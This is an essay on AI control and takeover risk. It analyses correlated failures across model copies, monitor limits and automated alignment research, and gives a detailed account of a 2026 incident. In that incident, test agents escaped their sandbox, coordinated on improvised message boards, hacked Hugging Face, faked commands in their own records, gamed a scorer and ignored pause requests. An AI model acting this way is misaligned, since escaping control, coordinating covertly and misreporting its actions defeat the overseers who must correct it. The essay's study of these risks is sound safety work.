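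The other two problems remain. The Lance Armstrong problem is that a test can't easily distinguish good conduct from well-hidden bad conduct. Armstrong, a cyclist, hid his doping from inspectors for years, so human-level ability is evidently enough to deceive human inspectors. The other is the King Lear problem, named after the king who had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters before he could see how they would behave with it. Similarly, an AI might behave well while people are in control and badly once it could take control itself. The latter situation matters most for non-participation, and no test of AIs under human control reproduces it properly.

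Many researchers have become more hopeful about the easier part of alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress in alignment research. One reason researchers are more hopeful is that language models pick up a good understanding of human values from the enormous amounts of human writing they learn from. This helps, but a model that understands what people want may still not act on it when nobody is watching.

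The same researchers are much less confident about stronger systems. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt said that once they are "qualitatively very superhuman", a lot of things start to break down. Both expect the worst difficulties above the human range, which supports treating the early standard as a separate and more achievable goal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects problems to be especially likely at a somewhat lower level, as systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, a transition that could fall inside the danger window. Far more actions become possible at that point, including deceiving people about what the systems have done.

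Limits are also more useful on human-level systems. Karnofsky suggests training an AI to write the code a particular person would write, rather than whatever code best achieves a goal, which would leave it less room for ambitious plans. Developers could also build systems whose goals extend only a few hours ahead, or systems with a lot of knowledge of alignment research and little of human psychology. He expects systems without such limits to be more powerful eventually. Until then, limited ones might do a lot of useful work, as long as developers don't also use them to race towards stronger models.

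### Why it may be harder

An earlier deadline leaves less time to find new methods. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) asks what developers could do if AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly arrived very soon, in a world otherwise much like the present. The essay therefore considers methods that people could already picture. An abstract of the essay lists rewarding AI systems accurately, making them behave well in situations unlike their training, removing weaknesses that they could exploit, and using AIs to check each other. All of these methods depend on careful testing, which takes time.

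He also hopes for what he calls digital neuroscience, the ability to read an AI's aims from its internal workings instead of guessing them from its behaviour. This would help a great deal with both the Armstrong and the King Lear problem. He expected researchers to achieve at least a basic version, one that could detect deception or a strange goal, if they had several decades, and thought the odds were about even if they had less than a decade. People working towards superintelligence in the 2040s could therefore plan on having such a tool, but those facing a danger threshold around 2030 probably couldn't.

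People can also check human-level work less consistently than the term "human-level" implies. Carlsmith expects even systems short of superintelligence to be strongly superhuman in some important areas. If a model is far better than its reviewers at finding security holes, for example, they may not recognise one it has left open on purpose, even if they can follow the rest of its work. There may also be too much work to check.

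### A million copies and one error in a million

An invented example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a developer runs a million copies of a human-level system, each of which completes 100 tasks a day. On average, one task in a million includes a serious unauthorised act, such as copying confidential files to an outside server. The expected number of such acts per day is

1,000,000 copies × 100 tasks × 1/1,000,000 = 100

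A person with that record would be an excellent employee. At 100 tasks a day, they would do something seriously wrong about once every 27 years on average, while the copies together do so 36,500 times a year.

People could not check all 100 million tasks a day. At five minutes each, that would take about a million reviewers working eight hours a day, roughly one for each copy. Checking a random 1% would take about 10,000 reviewers and would catch one of the 100 serious acts. An AI monitor would do much better. Suppose it catches 99% of serious acts and wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand. About 1,000 reviewers could handle the resulting 100,000 or so alarms a day, nearly all false, but one serious act a day would still get past the monitor.

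How bad this would be depends on what the acts have in common. A hundred unrelated thefts and shortcuts every day would be a serious security problem, but not a takeover. If the failures are independent, the daily total will almost always be between 70 and 130, and the chance that even 1% of the copies misbehave on the same day is practically zero.

But the copies all run on the same weights, so they are not independent. Suppose instead that the model has a single flaw, which some rare event triggers in every copy at once, perhaps a phrase in a document they all read or a real opportunity to seize power. If this happened once in 10,000 days, and each copy then committed one serious act, the average would still be one act per million tasks. But the developer would see no serious acts for about 27 years on average, and then a million in one day.

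Running more tests isn't enough to distinguish these two cases. If failures are independent and happen once in a million tasks, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is about e^(−n/1,000,000). Three million tasks without a failure would be good evidence, at the usual 95% level, that the true rate is below one in a million. The copies do that much work in about 43 minutes. With the shared flaw, however, even three billion tasks would not reveal the problem unless one of them included the trigger. Some systems may behave well only until they can take over, and that trigger would be the hardest to include in a test.

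Real failures will fall somewhere between these extremes, but an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 suggests that independence is a poor assumption. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Communication may explain their common behaviour as much as shared weights do. Either way, multiplying the agents' individual failure rates would have made a joint attack on this scale seem practically impossible.

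Shared weights also have an advantage. A developer that finds a flaw in a model can correct it once and replace every copy, whereas an employer who finds a bad habit in one worker has to look for it again in all the others. This makes early detection very valuable. In the first version of the example, where the flaw appears 100 times a day, the developer could have a repair running everywhere within weeks. The repair wouldn't reach stolen copies or customers who kept an older version, though, and it could go wrong everywhere at once. Jha and colleagues mention the worry that training a model to keep undesirable thoughts out of its written reasoning may teach it to hide its intentions. If that happened, the developer would lose its best warning sign in a million copies on the same day.

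AI monitors can also share the flaw. A monitor with the same weights as the system it watches might miss exactly the acts that the system is inclined to commit. Monitors from another developer would share fewer flaws with it, but probably still more than one would like, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

### What developers said about their models in 2026

Anthropic has published several assessments of whether its current models could cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, which is close to asking whether they meet the standard of non-participation. In February 2026, its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 put the risk at "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic described the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. The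 summary of the June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally gave the risk as "low", which Anthropic (2026) later corrected to "very low". By August, the company had raised its rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

These labels come from long arguments, and no measurement lies behind them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the August version in detail. It lists eight routes to catastrophe, among them holding back effort on safety research, corrupting the training data of future models, escaping with the weights and running undetected inside the company. It then divides the risk by type of misalignment and treats each part as a product:

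risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Most of the reassurance depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In tests, they were bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving incriminating thoughts out of what they wrote, and at disguising their actions. If the claim is right, a model with dangerous aims would probably have revealed them by now. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

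Arguments can have the same problem of shared flaws as populations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 95% chance Anthropic is right about covert capabilities. If it is right, the chance of dangerous misalignment is 1% and safeguards miss a tenth of the harm, which gives a risk of 0.1%. If it is wrong, the chance of misalignment is 20% and safeguards miss nine-tenths of the harm, which gives a risk of 18%. The weighted average is about 1%, ten times the 0.1% figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where Anthropic's central claim is false. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now. He also notes that the arguments, taken at face value, support "very low", and that Anthropic chose "low" because it was uncertain. That seems the right way to treat this kind of argument.

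He is less convinced that Anthropic would notice trouble. In one set of tests, he writes, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI led it to review its records. Three in 141,006 is about 21 per million. At that rate, the million copies in the example would commit about 2,100 serious acts a day. The comparison is very rough, because in these hacking tests models were instructed to attack something, and ordinary office work would presumably go wrong less often. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since built a system that detects attempts to probe or escape from a test as they happen.

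METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based on an unredacted copy of the February document that the public has not seen, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. In a separate review, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusions about automated AI research, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. This weakness affects estimates of how soon stronger systems will arrive more than judgments about whether present ones are loyal.

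The Hugging Face attack bears more directly on non-participation. OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape from a sealed test environment, and Carlsmith's list of rogue behaviours includes this kind of escape. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. So the agents broke serious rules for a narrow aim and showed no sign of seeking lasting power. Their motives are therefore mildly reassuring, but the rule-breaking is still quite worrying, because AIs that escape whenever it helps with a task will give any system with larger ambitions plenty of chances to act on them.

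Much of the case for calling the risk low has so far rested on what models can't do. In its pilot assessment of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) was more confident about harms that require long, reliable execution than about single damaging acts. The February 2026 argument also relied partly on the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. Much already depends on oversight as well. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic (2025) said that without monitoring, current models could "do a lot of quite scary things". A human-level system would by definition be reliable on complex tasks, so developers will no longer be able to point to unreliability when the danger threshold arrives. They will need direct evidence about what their systems would do with a real chance to take over.

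## Whether trial and error can still be relied on

Many researchers expect iterative deployment, in which developers correct faults as they appear, to supply the missing evidence about how AI systems behave when given real opportunities. But if human-level AI could take over, the first failure that nobody can correct may come earlier than developers plan for.

### The case for learning from each system

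OpenAI made the best-known version of the case in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is close in meaning to human-level AI. The essay argues that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to see what the systems do, adapt the economy and pass regulation. It recommends a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", partly because most expert predictions have been wrong and planning without real systems to look at is very difficult. The argument depends on people working out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

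Two years later the company presented this as a change of mind about AGI itself. It had once expected AI to go from solving toy problems to changing the world in a single moment. The only way to prepare for such a moment is to practise by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, so OpenAI at first held back GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* instead describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, each of which teaches developers how to make the next one safe. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the new account made the company more inclined to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

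Some researchers argue that developers can still rely on trial and error. Leike told Transformer that developers can "evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, thinks alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and because progress so far has been extremely smooth.

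Developers can also deliberately cause some failures early. In "model organisms" research, they try to produce a particular kind of misalignment in a real model to learn how easily it arises and which remedies work. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, values this work because it gives researchers a way to test and iterate. A failure in a laboratory does little harm, so the more failures researchers can produce there, the less they have to learn from accidents.

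### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2022 that people cannot rely on trial and error for the "first critical try", the first time they run a system able to kill everyone if its alignment has failed. He accepts that weaker systems provide plenty of information, and that people could probably solve alignment if they had decades and unlimited attempts. But a mistake on the critical try would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Such a system would also have options that weaker systems lacked, so methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on it.

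In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if people can see the problems and keep fixing them, humanity probably survives anyway, so alignment research should concentrate on the cases where this process breaks. A very fast takeoff breaks the process, as does a system that deceives its developers. Training on human approval also breaks it, though less obviously, because a system can learn to produce work that looks good to its reviewers but has problems they won't find.

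MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* also objects to the attitude behind iterative deployment. MIRI thinks that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, people should wait until they know how to build it safely, whereas OpenAI treats the same uncertainty as a reason to go ahead and find out.

Apart from the odds, Garriga-Alonso and Yudkowsky disagree about when trial and error works. It works only if serious failures happen before AI systems reach the danger threshold, people notice those failures and can undo the damage, and the lessons still apply to systems beyond the threshold. Garriga-Alonso thinks these conditions will hold for long enough, while Yudkowsky thinks they will stop holding when they are most needed.

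### An earlier try, on more familiar systems

If human-level AI could take over, the critical try comes sooner. Developers who expected to keep correcting mistakes until superintelligence would face it without having practiced on the systems between human level and superintelligence, which are the most like superintelligence itself.

On the other hand, the critical try involves systems much closer to those people have already tested. Yudkowsky's argument relies heavily on the difference in ability between the last safe system and the first dangerous one. If human-level AI is dangerous because of its numbers and access, those two systems might be the same model, with many more copies running. What developers had learned about the model's abilities would still be true, but its conduct might change because the copies would now have an opportunity that no earlier copy had.

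Garriga-Alonso's three reasons are also weaker against Karnofsky than against Yudkowsky. They explain why a new model is unlikely to arrive far ahead of all the others, but they don't limit how fast a company can start more copies of a model it already has, or how fast its customers give those copies passwords and money. Those changes can happen between training runs, when nobody has a particular reason to repeat the safety tests. Organisations are often slow to hand over access, as he could reply, but they also tend to do it without announcing a date.

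The word "first" also needs adjusting. A superintelligence that attempted a takeover would presumably succeed, so there would be only one try. Human-level copies might attempt one with a one-in-ten chance of success and fail, leaving people alive and much better informed. This is the feature of the human-level case that leaves the most room for error. It would still be reckless to count on it, since five independent attempts at those odds would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of producing at least one success.

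### Systems that behave well while they are weak

The main reason to doubt that failures will come early enough is Karnofsky's King Lear problem, that an AI may behave well only while people are in control. Trial and error corrects faults that show up, but a system that seeks power and understands its position has no reason to reveal this one until it is too late to correct. The system then passes every round of testing, and developers grow more confident each time.

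*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* compares an AI takeover to civil wars and revolutions. There are usually some warning signs, but people start fighting quickly once they see a chance to coordinate and win. Until then, people who want to revolt mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. Karnofsky imagines AI systems waiting in the same way, behaving well while people make more of them and put them to more uses. He expects scattered incidents along the way, but none that persuades the world to stop using AI.

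The comparison can also support a more hopeful expectation, because many revolts start too early. Russia's failed revolution of 1905 is a partly reassuring example. It gave the tsar's government twelve years to learn from it, but the government didn't learn enough to prevent the revolution of 1917.

Human-level systems might also act too early. They would judge their chances about as well as human conspirators, who often overrate theirs. Copies may have to ask each other whether they would join in, and people can intercept those messages, although copies of the same model might guess each other's answers. Some systems would expect their developer to replace them soon. And once many models exist, the first attempt will probably come from the most impatient or overconfident of them. An early, visible failure is therefore more likely, but people would learn mostly about impatient systems from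 it, and if developers then removed every model that acts too soon, the patient ones would remain.

A small calculation shows how much depends on people noticing. Let p be the chance that any one attempt succeeds and d the chance that people notice an attempt that fails. If attempts continue until one of them either succeeds or comes to light, the chance that people get a warning first is

(1 − p)d ÷ (p + (1 − p)d)

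| Chance that an attempt succeeds | People notice 90% of failures | People notice 50% | People notice 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 82% | 47% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

So people are no more likely to get a warning from systems that act at one-in-ten odds of success but hide nine-tenths of their failures than from systems that wait for even odds and hide almost nothing. The table's fixed p is also an optimistic assumption, because systems that fail unnoticed can learn from the attempt, which would raise their chances next time.

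### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on this is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, to work on separately and without internet access. Some problems may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198.

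*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces what happened next. On 8 July, a stuck agent left a request for help where other agents could read it. Over 50 agents joined this improvised message board within hours, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

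The agents organised themselves quickly. One coordinated the group and sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the group. About 700 agents took part when the group turned to Hugging Face on 11 July, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours.

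Many of them recognised that this was outside their task and did it anyway. OpenAI also quotes agents that refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". It describes others that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Another agent reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm, but changed its mind when a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

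The attack also could not have improved the agents' scores. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, and were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked because they expected it to also check whether they had used the permitted method. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

The attack is also relevant to Karnofsky's assumption that copies would coordinate. These agents had separate tasks and no human telling them to cooperate, yet within three days they had formed a working organisation, though some ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate in other settings and thinks the habit probably spread from there.

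### Who noticed, and when

An agent first left a note for other agents on 12 May, during a training run. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym test, but OpenAI's technical report records that on-call staff did not think they needed to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, engineers rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

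OpenAI did not end the attack either. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, largely because many of the agents' runs had finished, and the investigators could not find out why so many finished at once. Hugging Face cut off access the next day and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI then asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data.

OpenAI did not discover agents working inside its own systems until 19 July, when another alert led it to them. By then they had gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face a day later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that this happened when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its agents had taken and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

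Undoing the damage was easier than noticing it, but it still took several attempts. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, rebuilt the cluster, shut down the research model and locked away its weights. On 19 July, a different internal model in a separate test regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Ten days later, OpenAI found and shut down another version from the original model's family. The clean-up would have failed if an agent had stolen the weights.

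Other companies have had similar trouble, and the investigators mention reports that other developers' agents improvised message boards. Anthropic's belated check of its own records shows that a failure at one company can lead another to look for the same problem, which is how trial and error is supposed to work across an industry.

The dates also suggest roughly how long one round of correction takes. OpenAI published its list of changes on 26 August, 106 days after the first note on 12 May, and some of the changes were still unfinished. At that rate, a three-year takeoff has room for about ten rounds, one after another, and a six-month takeoff for fewer than two. Companies can work on several faults at once, and they should get faster with practice. But if the danger threshold comes at the start of takeoff, none of those rounds happens before it, and developers can learn beforehand only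 from systems like those of 2026.

### Two readings of the incident

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and on a hopeful reading it shows trial and error working about as well as anyone could ask. A serious failure happened while AI was still far too weak to take over. Hugging Face detected the intruder, and the public knew who was responsible within ten days of the break-in. OpenAI let outside investigators read more than a thousand unredacted records of its agents' actions and reasoning, changed its rules and paused some training.

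Christiano is much more pessimistic. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of his lectures, the attack unfolded almost like an attempted takeover. The main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Christiano also thinks humanity could struggle to recover from a similar incident with a far stronger model, which he calls GPT-10. Mowshowitz suspects that many people disagree with this claim. He lists several ways such an incident might still end well. For example, an AI might get its reward and lose interest, or decide not to attack because of the risks, or people might notice in time.

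The hopeful reading seems right that people could undo the damage, but it seems to overstate how well they noticed it. OpenAI missed several chances to stop its agents before the victim announced the break-in, even though the agents weren't hiding from people. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra worries most about this. The agents extensively researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records she and her colleagues examined contained faked commands, all apparently small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but she thinks they could easily have covered their tracks from human investigators if they had tried.

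To Cotra, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She imagines a takeover that starts inside an AI company, where agents keep a hidden group running, draw later and more capable models into it, and weaken the monitoring while the company hands them more and more of its work. Her estimate is a feeling about a trend, and readers might reasonably put the figure much lower. She also isn't sure there will be another warning this clear, because later groups could hide better and companies could play down what they find, and this worry is harder to dismiss.

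In the table's terms, the July agents acted at very poor odds, which is encouraging, and people noticed a failure that nobody had tried to hide. That is very weak evidence about d for systems that do try to hide their failures. The public's reaction to a warning matters too, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained soon after the attack that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. Christiano told Patel in November that developers' risk assessment and governance were probably still not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

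### Which lessons would carry over

OpenAI now requires automated monitors to read the agents' written reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When one of the most serious alarms goes off, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false. In July, the agents went from a single Hugging Face server to administrator access across several of its clusters in less than 13 hours, so such a rule could have made a real difference. It should also help against systems with worse motives, if the alarm goes off.

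The monitors themselves may carry over less well. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That result may overstate how well the system works, because OpenAI had used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this sort of behaviour. The agents also tried to disguise their actions but took surprisingly little care over their reasoning, which they seemed to assume the scorer would not read. A system that knew about the monitors and could keep its plans out of what it writes would be harder to catch.

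OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. It is less clear what they will learn from this. During one training run that contributed to the research model, complicated forms of cheating became more common, and the training rewarded them. The model had also trained while agents were using the earlier message board. So the engineers and the agents were both learning by trial and error, and the engineers' repair in early July held the agents back for about a day. According to Wiblin's summary of Christiano's lectures, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. A developer might then see fewer failures after each correction and conclude that the corrections are working.

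Telling these outcomes apart requires finding the cause of a failure as well as the sequence of events. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address its causes. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident could not answer these questions, because its agreement with OpenAI left out how the behaviour arose in training, how to fix it, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A test for King Lear's problem would have to answer the last of these.

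Some of the lessons probably do apply to human-level systems, which are closer to the agents of 2026 than a superintelligence would be. People can expect copies to find each other, to persist at impossible tasks and to break rules they have understood. Experience is a poor guide to much more advanced systems. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI admits that it doesn't know how to think about systems that could do tasks that would take a person centuries. By September 2026, its chief scientist was calling for "extreme caution" and for interventions broader than any one company could make, a less confident stance than that of 2023.

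Iterative deployment, in the literal sense of releasing a model and learning from its users, could not have revealed the fault in July, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. But it had produced useful protections for customers, which OpenAI had not applied to its own experiments. OpenAI later found that these protections, the instructions and software it uses for its public ChatGPT service, can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test.

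People also needed AI to learn what had gone wrong. Three investigators could not read all the records in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the attackers' own view of their actions. In one case, an AI analyst did not make clear that an attacker's conduct was plainly malicious, and a second suggested that the first had exaggerated. About one in twenty of the attackers had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them.

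## Whether alignment research can be left to AI systems

AI companies hope that AI will do most of the research needed to make its successors safe. People would then only have to align the systems that do the research, rather than work out for themselves how to align a superintelligence. But if human-level AI could take over, those systems may already be dangerous when they start work.

### From Superalignment to the plans of 2026

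In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research, so that it could help people align a stronger one. The title borrows a business term for the simplest version of a product that customers can use. Leike has also argued that checking research is generally easier than producing it. If so, people could supervise a system that does better research than they do.

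OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. Carlsmith quotes the team's aim of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then using vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. In Karnofsky's terms, that means running a great many copies of a human-level system, which he thinks could end in a takeover.

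OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured and gave it four years. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after it started. Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products.

The plan to have AI systems do alignment research continued after the team ended. Bowman, writing about Anthropic's strategy, called a similar stage "making the AI do our homework". OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a November 2026 post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei wrote that AI is an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research, but that people may not be able to trust its work. He also repeated that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier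 model after another without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

While the official plan keeps people in charge of the research, Christiano's account is less reassuring. According to Patel's summary of their interview, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion, the rapid jump in ability that might follow once AI automates AI research.

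Several approaches together could do better than any one of them. If three approaches each had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But approaches to alignment often share assumptions, and would fail together if those assumptions were wrong. People would also have to know which approach had worked before they relied on it to align a superintelligence.

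### Two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety* (March 2025), Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI helps developers build still better AI. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already run safely to improve their methods for building stronger systems safely, their ability to judge how dangerous a system is, and their ability to hold back development when they need to. These improvements let them safely use the next generation of AI for the same work. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

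Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI in the safety loop. AI could also strengthen defences, forecast risks, and help rival developers negotiate agreements and verify that everyone keeps them.

If AI does most of the capabilities research while people do the safety research, Carlsmith thinks disaster is likely on hard versions of the alignment problem unless people slow down a lot. MIRI's leadership, as he understands their view, instead thinks AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until people make radical progress themselves, probably after enhancing human intelligence, which would require a long pause. Carlsmith thinks such a pause would be hard to get, and that giving up on AI's help in advance would be extremely foolish on present evidence.

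AI could speed up both loops and still leave safety further behind. Suppose AI can do a share f of the work s times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Progress as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Suppose AI works 20 times as fast as people and can take over 95% of capabilities research, because most results there are easy to measure. Capabilities research then goes about 10 times as fast. If people can trust AI with only half of safety research, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast. These shares are invented, but they show how the work left to people limits the speedup. If people must still do half the work, safety research can never go more than twice as fast, no matter how many copies of the AI a developer runs.

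This limit is a problem for Karnofsky's hope that an automated workforce might do thousands of years of alignment research in a few months. Even a thousand years' worth in three months would be 4,000 times the human pace, so people could do at most one part in 4,000 of the work, including checking, and would have handed over nearly all of it to AI systems.

### When there is a sweet spot

Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the range of capability in which AI could radically improve the three things in the safety loop but could not yet disempower humanity, given the defences in place. How long AI stays in this range depends on the capability levels at which it becomes useful and dangerous, and on how fast it moves from one to the other.

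If only a superintelligence could take over, the sweet spot, in which AI can do alignment research but is too weak to take over, might last for most of takeoff. A developer could then run as many human-level systems as it could afford. If human-level AI could take over, the sweet spot would end much earlier, though AI would become useful no sooner. It would include only systems somewhat below human level and human-level systems that have little access or run in small numbers. Those restrictions would also limit how much research the human-level systems could do.

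The table shows how much safety research is done, in years of work at the human pace. It applies the earlier formula to the length of the sweet spot, again assuming that AI works 20 times as fast as people.

| Time in the sweet spot | AI can do half the work | AI can do nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 9 months | 1.4 years | 5.2 years |
| 18 months | 2.9 years | 10.3 years |

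Several of these cases are good enough if alignment needs another two years of work at the human pace, but none is if it needs thirty. Simon Lermen, commenting on a post about the sweet spot, compares alignment to an excavation site where nobody knows what lies under the surface. It might be all sand, so that more labour always helps, or there might be bedrock that only a brilliant new idea can break. He thinks sand over bedrock is more likely. If he is right, the table is too optimistic, since a large supply of human-level labour might clear the sand quickly and get no further.

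There could also be no sweet spot. Carlsmith notes that AI might become able to disempower humanity before it can do much for safety, because the two require different abilities. A system might be excellent at hacking, persuading people and coordinating with its copies, but have poor judgement about which research questions matter. The sweet spot would be wide for a system that is brilliant at mathematics and experimental design but clumsy at anything involving people or computer networks. Developers can widen the sweet spot to some extent through what they train their systems to do, but commercial demand tends to narrow it, since customers want systems that can use computers and work for a long time without help.

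AI may be able to help with some kinds of safety work, such as finding security holes or helping governments negotiate, well before it can do original alignment research. People could use this early help to strengthen their defences, which would raise the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous and give them more time to work with the better AI researchers that come later.

Carlsmith treats capability as a single quantity and mostly considers one developer at a time. A commenter on the essay objects that each developer has its own frontier and its own limit on what it can run safely. Research that one company does in the sweet spot would have to reach its competitors, who would then have to use it.

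AI systems beyond the sweet spot are in what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where they could disempower humanity and people depend on their choosing not to. He thinks AI could still help with safety there, provided people had made enough progress on its motives. He also stresses that the danger comes in degrees. A population of human-level copies is in the mild part of this zone if a takeover would need most of them to join in and would probably fail anyway. The human-level premise is therefore less damaging to the plan than it first appears, because people would still have a decent chance of catching a bad AI researcher, though the researchers may be past the danger threshold.

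### What automated researchers have managed so far

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence, from an experiment by people at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and UC Berkeley. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, seeking power, making up facts and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false beliefs). For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then spent up to 48 hours repeatedly proposing training methods, trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and sharing the results.

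Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. On every benchmark, the agents' score was the share of the possible improvement that they had achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method got zero if any benchmark didn't improve. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The researchers held back one further benchmark for each fault, and the agents' top method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

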